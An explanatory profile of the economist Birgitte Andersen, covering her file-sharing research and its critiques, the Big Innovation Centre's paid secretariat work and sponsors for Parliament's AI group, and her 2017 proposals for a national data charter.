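# Birgitte Andersen, the Big Innovation Centre and her views on AI policy

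## Who is Birgitte Andersen, and what is the Big Innovation Centre?

Birgitte Andersen is an economist of innovation who worked on patents and copyright before turning to AI. She is chief executive of the Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank and network organisation that dates from 2011, and Professor of the Economics and Management of Innovation at Birkbeck, a college of the University of London. Her views on AI policy have an audience largely because the centre has been the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers, since 2017. The centre runs the group's programme, events and publications.

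Innovation economists study how new ideas come into use, and why one invention reaches the market while another stays in the laboratory. One term that recurs in Andersen's work is *innovation ecosystem*, which means the firms, universities, investors, public bodies and rules whose interaction decides whether new ideas come into use. Contracts are a small part of it. A university and a company that want to do research together must first agree who will own what they find, and if they can't, sound science may never be used. The UK Intellectual Property Office therefore publishes model contracts, the Lambert toolkit. In a 2013 report Andersen and two colleagues urged the office to update it, and the 2016 edition added an agreement that lets both sides use the results, according to Birkbeck's *Developing a co-creation model for innovation in the UK and EU*, a case study of the researchers' influence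 on policy.

*Intangible assets* are things of economic value without physical form, such as patents, software, data and know-how. A music recording is also intangible, even when it is sold on a disc, and anyone who has it as a computer file can copy it for almost nothing. Andersen and Frenz (2010) explained in *Don’t blame the P2P file-sharers* that one person's listening does not use the music up for the next. Copyright still lets the owner exclude people who have not paid. The two economists considered investment in such works inherently risky because they cost a lot to make and very little to copy.

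### Academic career

Andersen has a PhD in economics, according to her Birkbeck staff page, *Prof Birgitte Andersen*, though the college does not name the university that awarded it. She worked at a University of Manchester research centre on innovation and competition from 1997 to 2000. Those dates come from *Professor Birgitte Andersen*, a profile by the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), a Cambridge network that connects academics with officials. She joined Birkbeck in 2000 and ran its postgraduate programmes in e-commerce until 2010. In July 2011 she took a second chair, in business and innovation, at Lancaster University, and she kept a part-time post at Birkbeck throughout her time there. Lancaster's *Professor Birgitte Andersen* now lists her as a former member of staff.

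Her research is mostly about intellectual property, the legal rights, such as patents and copyright, that let people own and sell their ideas. She wrote a book on the structure of patenting between 1890 and 1990, and with Federica Rossi she published several papers on how British universities manage their inventions and why markets for patents work badly. She has also published articles on copyright in the music industry from 2002 onwards. Birkbeck also credits her with journal articles on AI, but its list of her publications has none with AI in the title. The latest journal articles on that list date from 2012, and most of the later items are reports published by the Big Innovation Centre. The list may well be incomplete. Still, the peer-reviewed work behind her academic title is on intellectual property and innovation, and she did it before she took up AI policy.

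Some of Andersen's advisory roles are easier to confirm than others. In 2012 the European Commission appointed her rapporteur of a high-level expert group on open innovation and knowledge transfer, responsible for writing up its work. The Commission published the group's final report in 2014, listing her as second author. She co-wrote a 2010 study for the UK Intellectual Property Office on how knowledge flows out of universities, and the office helped to fund the 2013 report on contracts. Her Lancaster and Cambridge profiles both mention consultancy for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's patent and copyright agency, and for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. However, the two profiles share whole sentences and probably draw on the same CV, so they count as one source. Birkbeck separately mentions research with the OECD. Andersen has also been an expert witness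 for the defence in UK court cases about the use of intellectual property online.

Andersen's participation in the expert group is well attested, but the size of her influence is Birkbeck's own estimate. The college wrote its case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades university research and steers public money towards the best-graded departments, so it had a strong incentive to claim a large effect. It concluded that her work had "influenced the allocation of all funding" under Horizon 2020, the EU's €80 billion research programme, because the group's report fed into the programme's criteria. But she was one member of the group, and the Commission had other advisers.

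Andersen's most recent honour came in autumn 2025, when the Academy of Social Sciences, the UK's national academy for these disciplines, elected her one of 63 new fellows. It listed her as chief executive of the Big Innovation Centre. The academy selects fellows by independent peer review. Its president is the journalist Will Hutton, who has worked with Andersen at the centre since its launch.

### The file-sharing study

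In the 2000s, millions of people copied songs from one another's computers over peer-to-peer (P2P) networks without paying, while CD sales fell. Andersen's most disputed research examined whether the copying caused the fall, a question that troubled the music business. Industry Canada, the federal ministry then reviewing the country's copyright law, commissioned the research from Andersen and her Birkbeck colleague Marion Frenz.

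Most earlier studies had compared totals, such as a city's record sales and the share of its homes with internet access. Andersen wanted to ask individuals, so she designed a questionnaire, which the polling firm Decima Research put to 2,100 Canadians aged 15 and over by telephone in 2006. The interviewers asked how many CDs people had bought in 2005 and at what price, how many files they had downloaded, and why. The sample included large numbers of young people, French speakers and downloaders so that each group would be big enough to analyse. Of the respondents, 1,005 said they used P2P networks and 1,095 said they did not.

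*The impact of music downloads and P2P file-sharing* (Andersen and Frenz, 2007) reported the first results, which made news because they contradicted the record companies' claims. The two economists found no effect of downloading on purchases across the whole population, but they estimated that among downloaders, one more download a month raised purchases by 0.44 CDs a year.

That second number does not show that downloading increases sales. People who love music both download more and buy more, so the two would rise together even if downloading had no effect on sales or reduced them somewhat. Pollock made this objection in *New Study* soon after the report appeared. Andersen and Frenz were much bolder in their summary of findings than in their methods section, where, as Pollock also pointed out, they conceded that a survey taken at one moment "cannot prove causality".

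Later versions of the work made a weaker claim. In *The impact of music downloads and P2P file-sharing*, Andersen and Frenz (2008) reported that people who shared files bought neither more nor less music than people who did not, although very active sharers bought more than light ones. The main result of the 2010 article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics* was that there was no association.

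For that article they also tried to deal with the love-of-music problem. The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects how much a person downloads but has no other connection with how many CDs the person buys. Andersen and Frenz used people's ratings of their own internet skills. They predicted each person's downloads partly from those ratings, then checked whether the predicted downloads went with more or fewer CD purchases. The estimate was −0.050, which means roughly that people who download 10% more buy 0.5% fewer CDs. But the standard error was 0.089, so the data were compatible with anything from about 2% fewer CDs to about 1% more. With a range that wide, they failed to detect an effect, which is a poor basis for the article's conclusion that file-sharing "is not to blame for the decline in CD markets".

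The more interesting part of the article is about motives. Downloaders had estimated what share of their files they took for each of four reasons, and Andersen and Frenz related those shares to CD purchases for 496 of them:

| Reason for downloading | Estimated link with CD purchases |
|---|---|
| The album costs too much | −0.235 |
| To hear the music before buying | +0.196 |
| The music is not available elsewhere | +0.047 (not significant) |
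| Not wanting the whole album | −0.125 (not significant) |

Taken literally, the estimates mean that someone who downloaded only because of the price bought about a fifth fewer CDs than an otherwise similar person for whom price played no part, and someone who downloaded only to sample bought about a fifth more. Andersen and Frenz called the first effect market substitution and the second market creation, and argued that the two cancel out. The evidence is weaker than their text suggests. They gave a p-value below 0.001 for the sampling effect, but the standard error in their results table (0.096) implies a value closer to 0.04. The causation may also run the other way, since keen buyers may be more inclined to sample.

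The sharpest criticism came later, in the same journal and based on the same survey data. In *The impact of internet file-sharing on the purchase of music CDs*, Barker and Maloney objected mainly to Andersen and Frenz's exclusion of people who hadn't bought CDs. The 2010 analysis dropped all 424 respondents who bought none in 2005, on the ground that they might never have been CD buyers and so could not have caused the fall in CD sales. But that group would include anyone who had stopped buying CDs because free files were available. The survey also covered purchases in 2004, when nearly a third of these non-buyers had bought CDs.

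Barker and Maloney put these people back and compared each person's change in downloading between 2004 and 2005 with the same person's change in CD buying, which controls for a constant interest in music. They estimated that a 10% increase in downloads was associated with a fall of 0.47% to 0.61% in CD purchases. This effect is small, and it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes four people they had excluded for reporting more than 400 downloads a month. It is also about the same size as the −0.050 that Andersen and Frenz had obtained and treated as zero.

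Barker and Maloney are plainly right about how to handle non-buyers, and the 2007 claim that downloading raises sales no longer holds. The remaining dispute is whether the harm in this one survey was slight or undetectable. Neither answer supports the stronger conclusions people drew from the data. In *The True Price of Peer to Peer File Sharing*, a report on the website of the industry body Music Canada, Barker (2015) inferred that tougher copyright law "would substantially increase music purchases".

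The study gives a fair idea of how Andersen thinks about sharing and ownership. She tried to explain unpaid copying as behaviour with several motives, each with different consequences, whereas the record companies saw lost sales. She thought labels should respond by selling music more cheaply and in the forms people had come to prefer. She was not against copyright, which she described in the article as necessary for a market in recordings. But she doubted that stricter control of an intangible asset always makes it worth more, and another article of hers from 2010 is titled *Shackling the digital economy means less for everyone*. This work concerned CDs and came years before she worked on AI, so her later positions can't easily be inferred from it.

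### The Big Innovation Centre

The centre began as a project inside the Work Foundation, an older think tank that studies employment. The foundation and Lancaster University launched it in September 2011, as Dunn (2011) noted in *big innovation centre*, a University of Leicester blog post. Andersen was director, and Hutton, a former editor-in-chief of *The Observer* who had run the Work Foundation until 2008, chaired the steering group. Vince Cable, then business secretary, opened the centre on 8 September. In the summer of 2014 it separated from the Work Foundation and became an independent company.

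The Big Innovation Centre was founded to make the UK a "global innovation hub" by 2025. In *A step-change for UK growth and innovation*, the essay they wrote for the launch, Andersen and Hutton (2011) argued that universities, banks, laws, railways and even "the sheer weight of history" shape how new technologies spread and what companies can do with them. They wanted an "enterprising state", a government that invests in promising fields and brings business, finance and research together, and warned of a decade of stagnation without one.

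Companies provided most of the Centre's funding. The Big Innovation Centre names ten corporate sponsors at launch, including Google, Barclays, BAE Systems, GSK and Unilever, alongside the government's Technology Strategy Board, a group of universities and two wealthy individuals. The public body that then funded English universities added £40,000 a year in 2012–13. Andersen and Hutton described the arrangement as "business-backed, but independent in view". Sponsors could have an interest in the subjects under discussion. In launch week, Andersen joined a panel debate at Google's London office about how film-makers and newspapers could earn money online, a question in which Google had an obvious stake.

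In its early years the centre held roundtables with officials and wrote reports on innovation policy. In *Catapult to Success* (2013), the best documented of these reports, Andersen compared technology centres across Europe and proposed ways to measure the performance of the UK's new Catapult Centres, which help firms bring technologies to market. According to Birkbeck, the government's innovation agency asked for the study and adopted its recommendations.

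The centre has described itself in several ways since. In a 2017 press release it called itself a "business-led open innovation consultancy" that served big companies and public bodies. On a later page, written when enthusiasm for cryptocurrency was high, it presented itself as a think tank for AI, blockchain, digital finance and the metaverse, and listed the Bank of England, Microsoft and Unilever among its clients. By 2026 it had dropped the metaverse from its description, and its *Shaping the future of innovation and technology* begins by calling the centre "an independent think tank".

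Andersen's title has also changed. She was director in 2011 and "CEO and CoCreator" in the 2017 press release. In 2026 the centre calls her "Founder and CEO" on its main page and "CEO and Co-founder" in *Leadership and Advisors*. Co-founder fits the history best, because the Work Foundation and Lancaster started the project, Birkbeck wrote that Andersen "was recruited" to it, and she and Hutton relaunched it as a separate company in 2014.

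The centre's labels have changed more than its business. In both 2017 and 2026 it combined policy work with services to organisations, and its current services range from research reports and parliamentary briefings to strategic advice on making money from data, patents and know-how. Andersen's staff page at Birkbeck describes the commercial side more openly than the centre's own site does. It refers to an "exclusive technology & innovation network" whose events and think-tank work help companies "promote their public image", develop their markets and find suppliers.

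## What does she do for Parliament's AI group, and who pays for it?

As head of the Big Innovation Centre, Andersen is responsible for the APPG AI's secretariat, though MPs and peers chair the group's meetings. Companies, law firms and universities have paid the centre for its secretariat work for most of the group's existence.

### What an all-party group is

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) cover subjects or countries that interest their members, but they "are not official parliamentary bodies", as the House of Commons Committee on Standards wrote in *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023). A registered group may still describe its activities as "parliamentary", use a portcullis badge and book rooms on the parliamentary estate, so outsiders can easily mistake its reports for publications of Parliament.

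A select committee has much more official standing than an APPG. For example, the House of Commons appoints the Committee on Standards and publishes its reports, and the committee can order any MP to appear before it and hand over documents. An APPG can't make anyone attend. The APPG AI brochure for 2026–27 describes an evidence meeting as "a formal gathering", which is correct only in the narrow sense that any meeting with an outside speaker counts as formal under the rules the Committee on Standards drafted for these groups.

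Four parliamentarians lead the AI group. Its co-chairs are Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. Its vice-chairs are Dawn Butler, also a Labour MP, and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer. Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin, who belong to no party group, are honorary vice-chairs. Another 30 MPs and 13 peers are members. The group used to have far more officers, but fifteen left their posts on a single day in December 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024), which reproduces entries from the official register. New rules limiting every group to four officers came into force the following March.

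### Planning the programme and recruiting supporters

The programme for 2026 and 2027 has seven evidence meetings a year, on subjects including driverless cars, AI in the welfare system, robotics and economic inequality. It also includes joint events, such as a breakfast in June 2026 with the four regulators that oversee competition, finance, data protection and communications. The brochure has a list of questions, often a long one, for each evidence meeting.

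It is not clear who picks the subjects. The centre describes its task as "delivering" the programme, while an advisory board of outside organisations gives feedback and helps the officers shape strategy. One entry, for a meeting on human autonomy in May 2027, ends with what looks like a drafter's pitch to colleagues, on the grounds that no existing meeting covers the topic, "making this a uniquely fresh and necessary addition". Somebody evidently proposes topics in writing, probably the centre, since it runs the programme and is the group's point of contact.

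The centre also recruits supporters. Anyone can open a free account and read the group's reports. Organisations can become "associates", which hear about events before the public and appear in a directory, according to the centre's page for the group, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. An earlier leaflet, *2021 APPG AI Membership*, offered standard members priority booking for in-person events, the right to add their publications to the group's library and, under special rules, the chance to host fringe events. The centre also arranges receptions for about 200 people, typically in Parliament and often with an outside partner.

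Outside organisations can get most closely involved by joining the advisory board. It meets four times a year, always on the day of an evidence meeting. The 2026–27 board has 20 members. Thirteen come from business, including Meta, BT, Santander, Capgemini, Deloitte and the law firm CMS. Four are universities (Brunel, Queen Mary, Sheffield and Surrey). The other three are the British Standards Institution (BSI), the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

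### The meeting of 26 January 2026

At the group's first meeting of 2026, for example, five people gave evidence on the next wave of AI technology. Each gave a short prepared statement, and parliamentarians then asked questions. The meeting ran from five to seven in the evening in a House of Lords committee room, on the same date as the group's annual general meeting. The centre published the statements and a summary in APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026).

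Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had left Meta as chief AI scientist about a month earlier, spoke online. He told the group not to judge future AI by today's language models, because the next systems will understand the physical world as well as text. He said he is building such systems at his new company, AMI Labs. His main political worry was that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants owned by a few American or Chinese firms. He wanted other governments to support open models, which anyone can adapt, and proposed that countries train a shared model while keeping their own data. He wanted rules for applications that affect people's lives but none for research, arguing that heavy rules would favour the large firms that can afford to comply.

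The other speakers were more specific. Viv Kendon, a physicist at Strathclyde, compared quantum computing to ordinary computing in the 1980s and saw "scant evidence" so far that it gives AI a decisive advantage. Mihaela van der Schaar of Cambridge wanted the NHS to become a testing ground for agentic AI, systems that make decisions and take actions as well as answer questions. She also argued that regulators should monitor medical AI continuously instead of approving it once. Bob De Caux, chief AI officer of the software company IFS, asked for clear responsibility when an agent acts, including incident reports. Mark Taylor, a partner at the law firm Osborne Clarke, suggested simpler copyright rules for making synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records.

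Andersen was the meeting's rapporteur. She signed the preface, and a photograph shows her with the speakers and parliamentarians, but the report has no remarks by her from the discussion itself. The preface is mostly a summary of what others said, so it is weak evidence of her own opinions. (At a meeting on privacy in May 2025 she took a more visible part and gave the closing speech, which APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) includes.)

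Whoever writes the summary chooses what to include, and the group's report leaves out what was probably the most useful exchange of the evening for a legislator. The law firm CMS included it in its own notes, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliamentarians asked whether the UK needs an AI bill. LeCun favoured one only if it would speed progress, for example by building infrastructure. De Caux preferred rules for each sector, Kendon thought it was too early, and van der Schaar wanted regulators to understand the technology first and not to copy either the United States or the EU. The group's report does include LeCun's general views on regulation, with a caveat in its introduction that it does not cover every point.

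The report also lists five "immediate priorities" for the UK, "based on the evidence presented". The first is to lead the world in deploying agentic AI. Van der Schaar and De Caux had argued for something like this, but LeCun had not. According to CMS, he expected future systems not to be agentic models, because those are too hard to control. The same priority includes regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision), which none of the five printed statements mentions, though they may have come up in discussion. The list is still better read as the secretariat's synthesis than as the witnesses' shared conclusions. It is unsigned, so it can't simply be attributed to Andersen either.

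### Who has paid

The centre provides the group with services rather than cash, known as a benefit in kind, and outside organisations pay the centre. Parliament's register of all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) lists these organisations. Parallel Parliament has the register's entries up to early 2024, and the civic technology charity mySociety tracks later changes in *APPG Register Changes*.

| Period of entry | Organisations named as paying the centre |
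|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| July 2017 to July 2020 (three yearly entries) | None named |
| January 2020 to January 2021 | Blue Prism, BSI, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
| January 2021 to January 2023 | BSI, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
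| January 2023 to January 2025 | Brunel, BSI, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | AMI Limited, Brunel, BSI, BT, Capgemini, Centre for the Governance of AI, CMS, Cognizant, Deloitte, Duolingo, EY, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK, Osborne Clarke, Queen Mary, Santander, Uptitude, WindWorkX |
| January to October 2026 | None named |

Deloitte is in every list that names the funders. Microsoft and Oracle paid only in 2020, when the thirteen funders also covered printing, venues and travel. The 2024–25 list is the longest, with nineteen funders, including Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency.

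The centre valued its services for 2024–25 at between £90,001 and £91,500. If the payers' contributions added up to that sum, they averaged about £4,800 each, but the centre may have collected more or less, because the band is the value of what the group received. No benefit is on record for the following three months. According to mySociety, the centre registered a new benefit on 30 March 2026, worth £49,501 to £51,000, for the period from 26 January to 20 October. That is about a quarter less per month than before.

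The 2026 entry contains only the centre's name and the word "Secretariat". The centre may have been covering the cost from its general income, or sponsors may still have been paying without the centre listing them. Such a brief entry does not rule out sponsors. The APPG on Data Centres first registered its secretariat in the same way, then amended the entry in May 2026 to add that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying for it. mySociety's comparison of the May and June 2026 registers includes that correction but no change for the AI group.

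### Does payment bring access?

Nearly all the organisations that paid in 2024–25 were on the advisory board. An undated list on the centre's page *APPG AI Advisory Board* has 24 members, including 17 of the 19 payers. The payer "AMI Limited" is probably an eighteenth, since the board member "AIM Limited" looks like the same company with two letters swapped. Only Hewlett Packard Enterprise is clearly absent. Meta, IFS and the University of Surrey were on the board but not on the list of payers, so either a seat does not require payment or they joined after the centre filed its entry. Of the 20 organisations on the 2026–27 board, 13 had paid in 2024–25.

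Some of these organisations also supply witnesses. Taylor's firm, Osborne Clarke, paid in every period from 2020 to 2025, and De Caux's company, IFS, has a seat on the board. Their biographies in the January 2026 report mention neither connection, although the report has a page thanking supporters. Santander's head of data, privacy and AI risk gave evidence in May 2025, when the bank was also paying. Taylor's request for clearer copyright law on synthetic data reappeared, in weaker form, among the five priorities. This shows how a paying firm can get its concern into a document with "parliamentary" on the cover, but not that Taylor's firm bought a recommendation. The legal uncertainty is real, and an unpaid expert could have raised it.

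Company funding of APPGs was a problem before the AI group existed. The news site openDemocracy found that weapons makers and private healthcare firms were among the companies that funded them. The Committee on Standards, which had begun an inquiry in October 2020, warned that APPGs could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies in effect buying access to politicians. In its final report in 2023, the committee still found a significant risk of improper influence by companies or hostile foreign states.

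The committee still decided against banning outside secretariats. Several groups had said they depended on them, and it found little support for a ban in either House. It proposed stricter rules for groups that receive more than £1,500 a year in outside benefits. Those groups must now publish an annual report and a statement on whether a foreign government is behind their funding, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups*. The rules that took effect in March 2024 also bar foreign governments from providing or funding a secretariat, require each group to have at least 20 members and stop MPs from being officers of more than six groups, PoliticsHome reported in *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024).

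These rules restrict foreign governments much more than companies. In December 2025 the committee found that the MP Neil Shastri-Hurst had breached the code of conduct by not properly checking who was funding his defence technology group. The money came from a company that the Israeli government controls, according to Beyond the Vote's *4th Report* (2025). A British bank or law firm may pay for a secretariat, provided the group declares it.

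Defenders of the arrangement can point to that declaration, the officers from three parties and the range of witnesses. *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, a King's College London guide for researchers, explains that outside money also pays for research and public events that a group could not otherwise afford. The centre also says it has always followed anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines.

Disclosure is a good answer for 2024–25, when anyone could look up all nineteen names, but a poor one for 2026 and for the years after July 2017. The officers' independence is easier to defend. In *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*, a June 2025 article for the *New Statesman*, Clement-Jones called for clear rules on bias, privacy and transparency, and wanted AI developers to pay for the creative works they train on, positions few technology companies would have asked him to take. The variety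 of witnesses is less convincing. The January 2026 panel combined universities and business, but no trade union or consumer group spoke, and nobody on it argued for a general law to regulate AI. LeCun compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915, and the panel included no researcher who takes the danger more seriously and could have answered him.

### Status and influence

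The group's brochure wrongly claims that it is the "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI within Parliament. An APPG has no official status, so it can't speak for Parliament, and it is hardly permanent, since it must elect its officers every year. Between February and April 2026, 26 groups disappeared from the register. Parliament has also had other forums on AI. The House of Lords had a select committee on AI in 2017–18, chaired by Clement-Jones, and MPs and peers registered a related group in April 2026, listed in Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026). The word "only" was added after the 2021 leaflet. The University of Sheffield repeated the claim almost word for word when one of its professors joined the group's advisory board, in *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board*.

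The other claim is that the centre "is appointed by the UK Parliament" as secretariat. Parliament does not appoint secretariats for informal groups. Elsewhere, the same brochure describes the centre as "appointed as the Group's Secretariat", which is accurate if the group's members chose it. Saying that Parliament appointed the centre makes a private company with paying sponsors look like an official contractor.

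The group can attract attention. LeCun and the heads of large firms' AI teams give it their time, four regulators agreed to a joint event, and CMS writes up its meetings for clients. The 2021 leaflet also lists work on consultations about AI strategy, data strategy and corporate governance. But none of this shows that a law or a government decision changed because of the group. Clement-Jones, who co-founded it, is best placed to know, and in his article he credits the centre only with running the group, which he says is "still ably administered by the Big Innovation Centre". He wrote that he had been debating and advising on AI ever since the group began, but he did not name a policy that it had changed, and he complained that the government's promised regulation of the most powerful models was coming more slowly than he had hoped.

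## What did she argue about data and the state's role in AI?

Andersen set out her views on AI most clearly in late 2017, when the parliamentary group was less than a year old. Her main text is *Data is the fuel for AI* (2017), an article in the London business newspaper City A.M. on 4 December. A week earlier, the government had published its Industrial Strategy, a plan to raise productivity in which AI was one of four "grand challenges". Andersen welcomed the plan in the article and in a Big Innovation Centre press statement, but thought it lacked several things.

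### From trust to growth

Andersen argued that AI systems need data, but people and companies hold theirs back because they fear that someone will abuse it. In her view, if everyone agreed on rules for using data, people and companies would have more trust in the organisations that hold it and would share more. The shared data would then produce new services, economic growth and better welfare.

The first step in her argument is uncontroversial, at least for systems that learn from examples, but the steps about trust need more support than she gave them. In *A New Future!* (2017), a longer piece for that autumn's party conferences, Andersen wrote that many people are "extremely wary about abuse" and that money seldom persuades them to release their data, but she cited no survey. She relied on an estimate by the consultancy BCG that uses of personal data could be worth €1 trillion a year in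 Europe by 2020, two-thirds of it to consumers.

The obstacle was different in the one case she knew at first hand. In 2013 the centre and Camden Council in London held a hackathon, a day when programmers tried to use data to improve housing repairs, policing and ambulance services. They made little progress because nobody had "confident authority" to release even anonymised records, and some central subjects, such as social housing, had no reported data to release. Fear of a public backlash may have made officials cautious, but Andersen didn't show that it had. A charter might still have helped by telling officials what they were allowed to publish.

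Good rules do not guarantee that people will share their data, either. The government's *Smart data phase 1 discussion paper* is about schemes that let customers pass their data from one company to another. It includes an estimate that more sharing of personal data could bring £27.8 billion a year, and a warning that setting up the schemes may not be enough, because too few customers may know about them or take part.

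Andersen compared data to coal, oil and electricity, which powered earlier industrial revolutions. Unlike coal, data is not used up, so many companies can learn from the same hospital records. She had made the same point about music recordings in 2010. If one more use leaves nobody worse off, restricting access to data is wasteful, so her case for sharing it is stronger than it would be for oil.

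Reuse can still do harm. Each new holder of the hospital records is another possible source of leaks, and a patient can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. Collecting data also costs money, so a company that must hand its data to everyone may not bother to gather it.

### A data charter and "fair use"

Andersen's main proposal was a data charter, a public statement of what organisations may and may not do with personal and business data. The government would agree it with "stakeholders". In her conference piece she wanted companies' AI ethics boards to use it as a reference, and thought it could become the basis for a consumer watchdog. People would also be able to look up their own public records. She described the charter as a shift from controlling data to governing its use. She listed its aims but not its rules, so a reader can't tell whether it would, for example, let an insurer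 buy someone's shopping history.

She was more specific about two of its principles. The first was an "opt-in unless you opt-out" default, under which people would share data from birth unless they refused. She reasoned that data is like a telephone, which is of little use if no one else is connected. The second was "fair use", an idea from American copyright law that lets people use parts of a protected work without permission for purposes such as criticism and research. Andersen wanted to let people use others' personal and business data as long as they did not compete with its owners or reduce the owners' ability to make money from it.

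This test is sensible for a song or a database but poor for private life. Publishing a neighbour's medical history causes harm that has nothing to do with lost income, because the publisher is not competing with the neighbour, who was probably not planning to sell it.

The test also does little about monopoly. In its evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI, the Big Innovation Centre (2017) offered the charter when asked how to deal with large companies' data monopolies. But a start-up that wants a search engine's data to build a better search engine is a competitor, so fair use would not cover it. The principle would mostly help people in other fields, such as a transport planner who wants to use mobile phone records.

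The charter is also a rare case in which a proposal can be followed from the secretariat to the parliamentary group. In that evidence, dated September 2017, the centre presented the charter as its own idea and attributed to the group only a call for a review of existing data law. The group's findings for the year, APPG AI (2017), then included a "National Data Charter" among the recommendations. The group had held a meeting on "data capitalism" in June, so its members may have reached the idea through their own discussions. Still, the simplest explanation is that they took it from the organisation that ran their programme. (Clement-Jones was leading both the Lords committee and the group at the time, and the centre disclosed its work for the group in its evidence.)

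### The driverless car

Andersen wanted data sharing to be part of the "social contract" between each person and society. In her most far-reaching example, she argued that just as drivers must have a licence and insurance, "users of a driverless car should be required to share their data". She did not say which data she meant, who would receive it or what a user could refuse.

If a driverless car brakes hard at a junction because a hedge had hidden a cyclist, the sensor recording would help the manufacturer improve the software and help a regulator check whether other models have the same weakness. It would also show the council that it should cut the hedge. The comparison with insurance works well here. Insurance is compulsory because bad driving hurts other people, and withholding the record of a near miss could hurt them too.

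But the same car may also record that its passenger visits a clinic every Tuesday, and a camera in the cabin may show who comes along. Sharing this data would not make roads safer, though many businesses would like it. A duty to share "their data" would cover both kinds of data. It would also affect the cyclist, who is in the recording but never agreed to anything by getting into the car.

Her texts also differ on whether people could refuse to share their data. In the conference piece, they could opt out, but in the article, published that December, users of driverless cars had to share it. Perhaps she meant the opt-out as a general rule and compulsion as an exception for risky activities, but she didn't say so. In an undated set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Data Capitalism, and the Tech Giants*, Andersen described the social contract in a third way, as "benefits in exchange for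 sharing data, as with patents". The patent bargain is voluntary, since inventors can either publish an invention in return for a temporary exclusive right or keep it secret.

The patent comparison is useful mainly for the difference it reveals. A patent holder gets something that people who keep their inventions secret do not, whereas a driver gets safer roads whether or not her own car contributes data. She therefore has little reason to volunteer it, and if everyone reasons this way, the data never gets collected. This is the best argument for compulsion, but in the rest of the article people share willingly because they trust the rules.

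Data protection law creates a further difficulty, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to apply in the UK from May 2018, requires consent to be a free choice that a person makes by some positive act and can later withdraw. An opt-out default therefore isn't consent, and agreeing to hand over data because the car won't otherwise start usually isn't either. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Parliament can legally require a company to disclose certain records, and then the company doesn't need the passenger's agreement. The purpose must still be more specific than "everyone's collective good", and the data must be limited to what that purpose requires.

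Only a narrow version of her proposal withstands these objections, one in which car companies give safety data to regulators. Parliament later did roughly this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which lets ministers require the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to collect and share information, chiefly so that regulators can check safety and inspectors can investigate incidents. The Act puts passengers under no general obligation to share their data.

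### Is technology neutral?

In the same article, Andersen wrote that "technology is essentially neutral". She continued that robots do not decide to take anyone's job, and that the responsibility lies with "the people who write the algorithms". This view is attractive because it lets nobody blame a machine. When a bank's software refuses a loan unfairly, someone at the bank chose to use it. The same language model can also help one person learn chemistry and another write fraudulent emails, so it seems odd to call the model good or bad.

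Many scholars of technology disagree. The best-known statement of their case is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. One of Winner's examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed. It was expensive and suited only large farms, so many small growers gave up tomatoes and thousands of pickers lost their work. Nobody had plotted against them, but in Winner's view the design itself favoured some people over others, whatever its users intended.

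Andersen partly answers this objection in her sentence about the people who write algorithms, where she admits that programmers build choices into their work. But if they do, the finished product is no longer neutral, so she can't easily hold both views. She also focuses too narrowly on programmers, since managers set their goals and customers decide whether to use a system to help staff or to replace them.

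If technology is neutral, rules about its use, such as a data charter, are enough, but if designs favour some people, someone needs to inspect them before they come into use. The APPG AI findings were firmer on this than Andersen's article, and included calls for independent audits of algorithms, standard records of how organisations reach automated decisions, and accountability for the results.

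### What happened to the data proposals

No government had adopted a charter of the kind Andersen wanted by late 2026. In a Commons debate in January 2018, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the minister Margot James promised a "digital charter" to support innovation and growth. That charter came from the Conservatives' manifesto of May 2017, which predates Andersen's article. The Data and AI Ethics Framework, which the government launched in December 2025, is a partial counterpart to what Andersen proposed. It is for people who use data and AI in the public sector, according to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), and is not an agreement with the public about what private companies may do.

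When Andersen wrote, the government had already promised two institutions. She welcomed both, but neither lasted.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation opened in 2018. Early on, ministers said it could become an independent body with legal powers to examine how the public sector uses algorithms. It never did, and the government closed its advisory board in September 2023 without announcing it, The Record reported. In February 2024 the centre took a new name, announced in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. Eleven months later the government divided its staff among other teams, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Those teams continue some of its work, but the country has no separate body of the kind Andersen had praised for "putting ethics at the heart" of AI policy.

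The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers, met for the last time on 21 June 2023. According to its official page, *AI Council*, safe and ethical data sharing was one of its three main subjects. It published a study of legal arrangements for looking after data on other people's behalf. The page does not list Andersen as a member.

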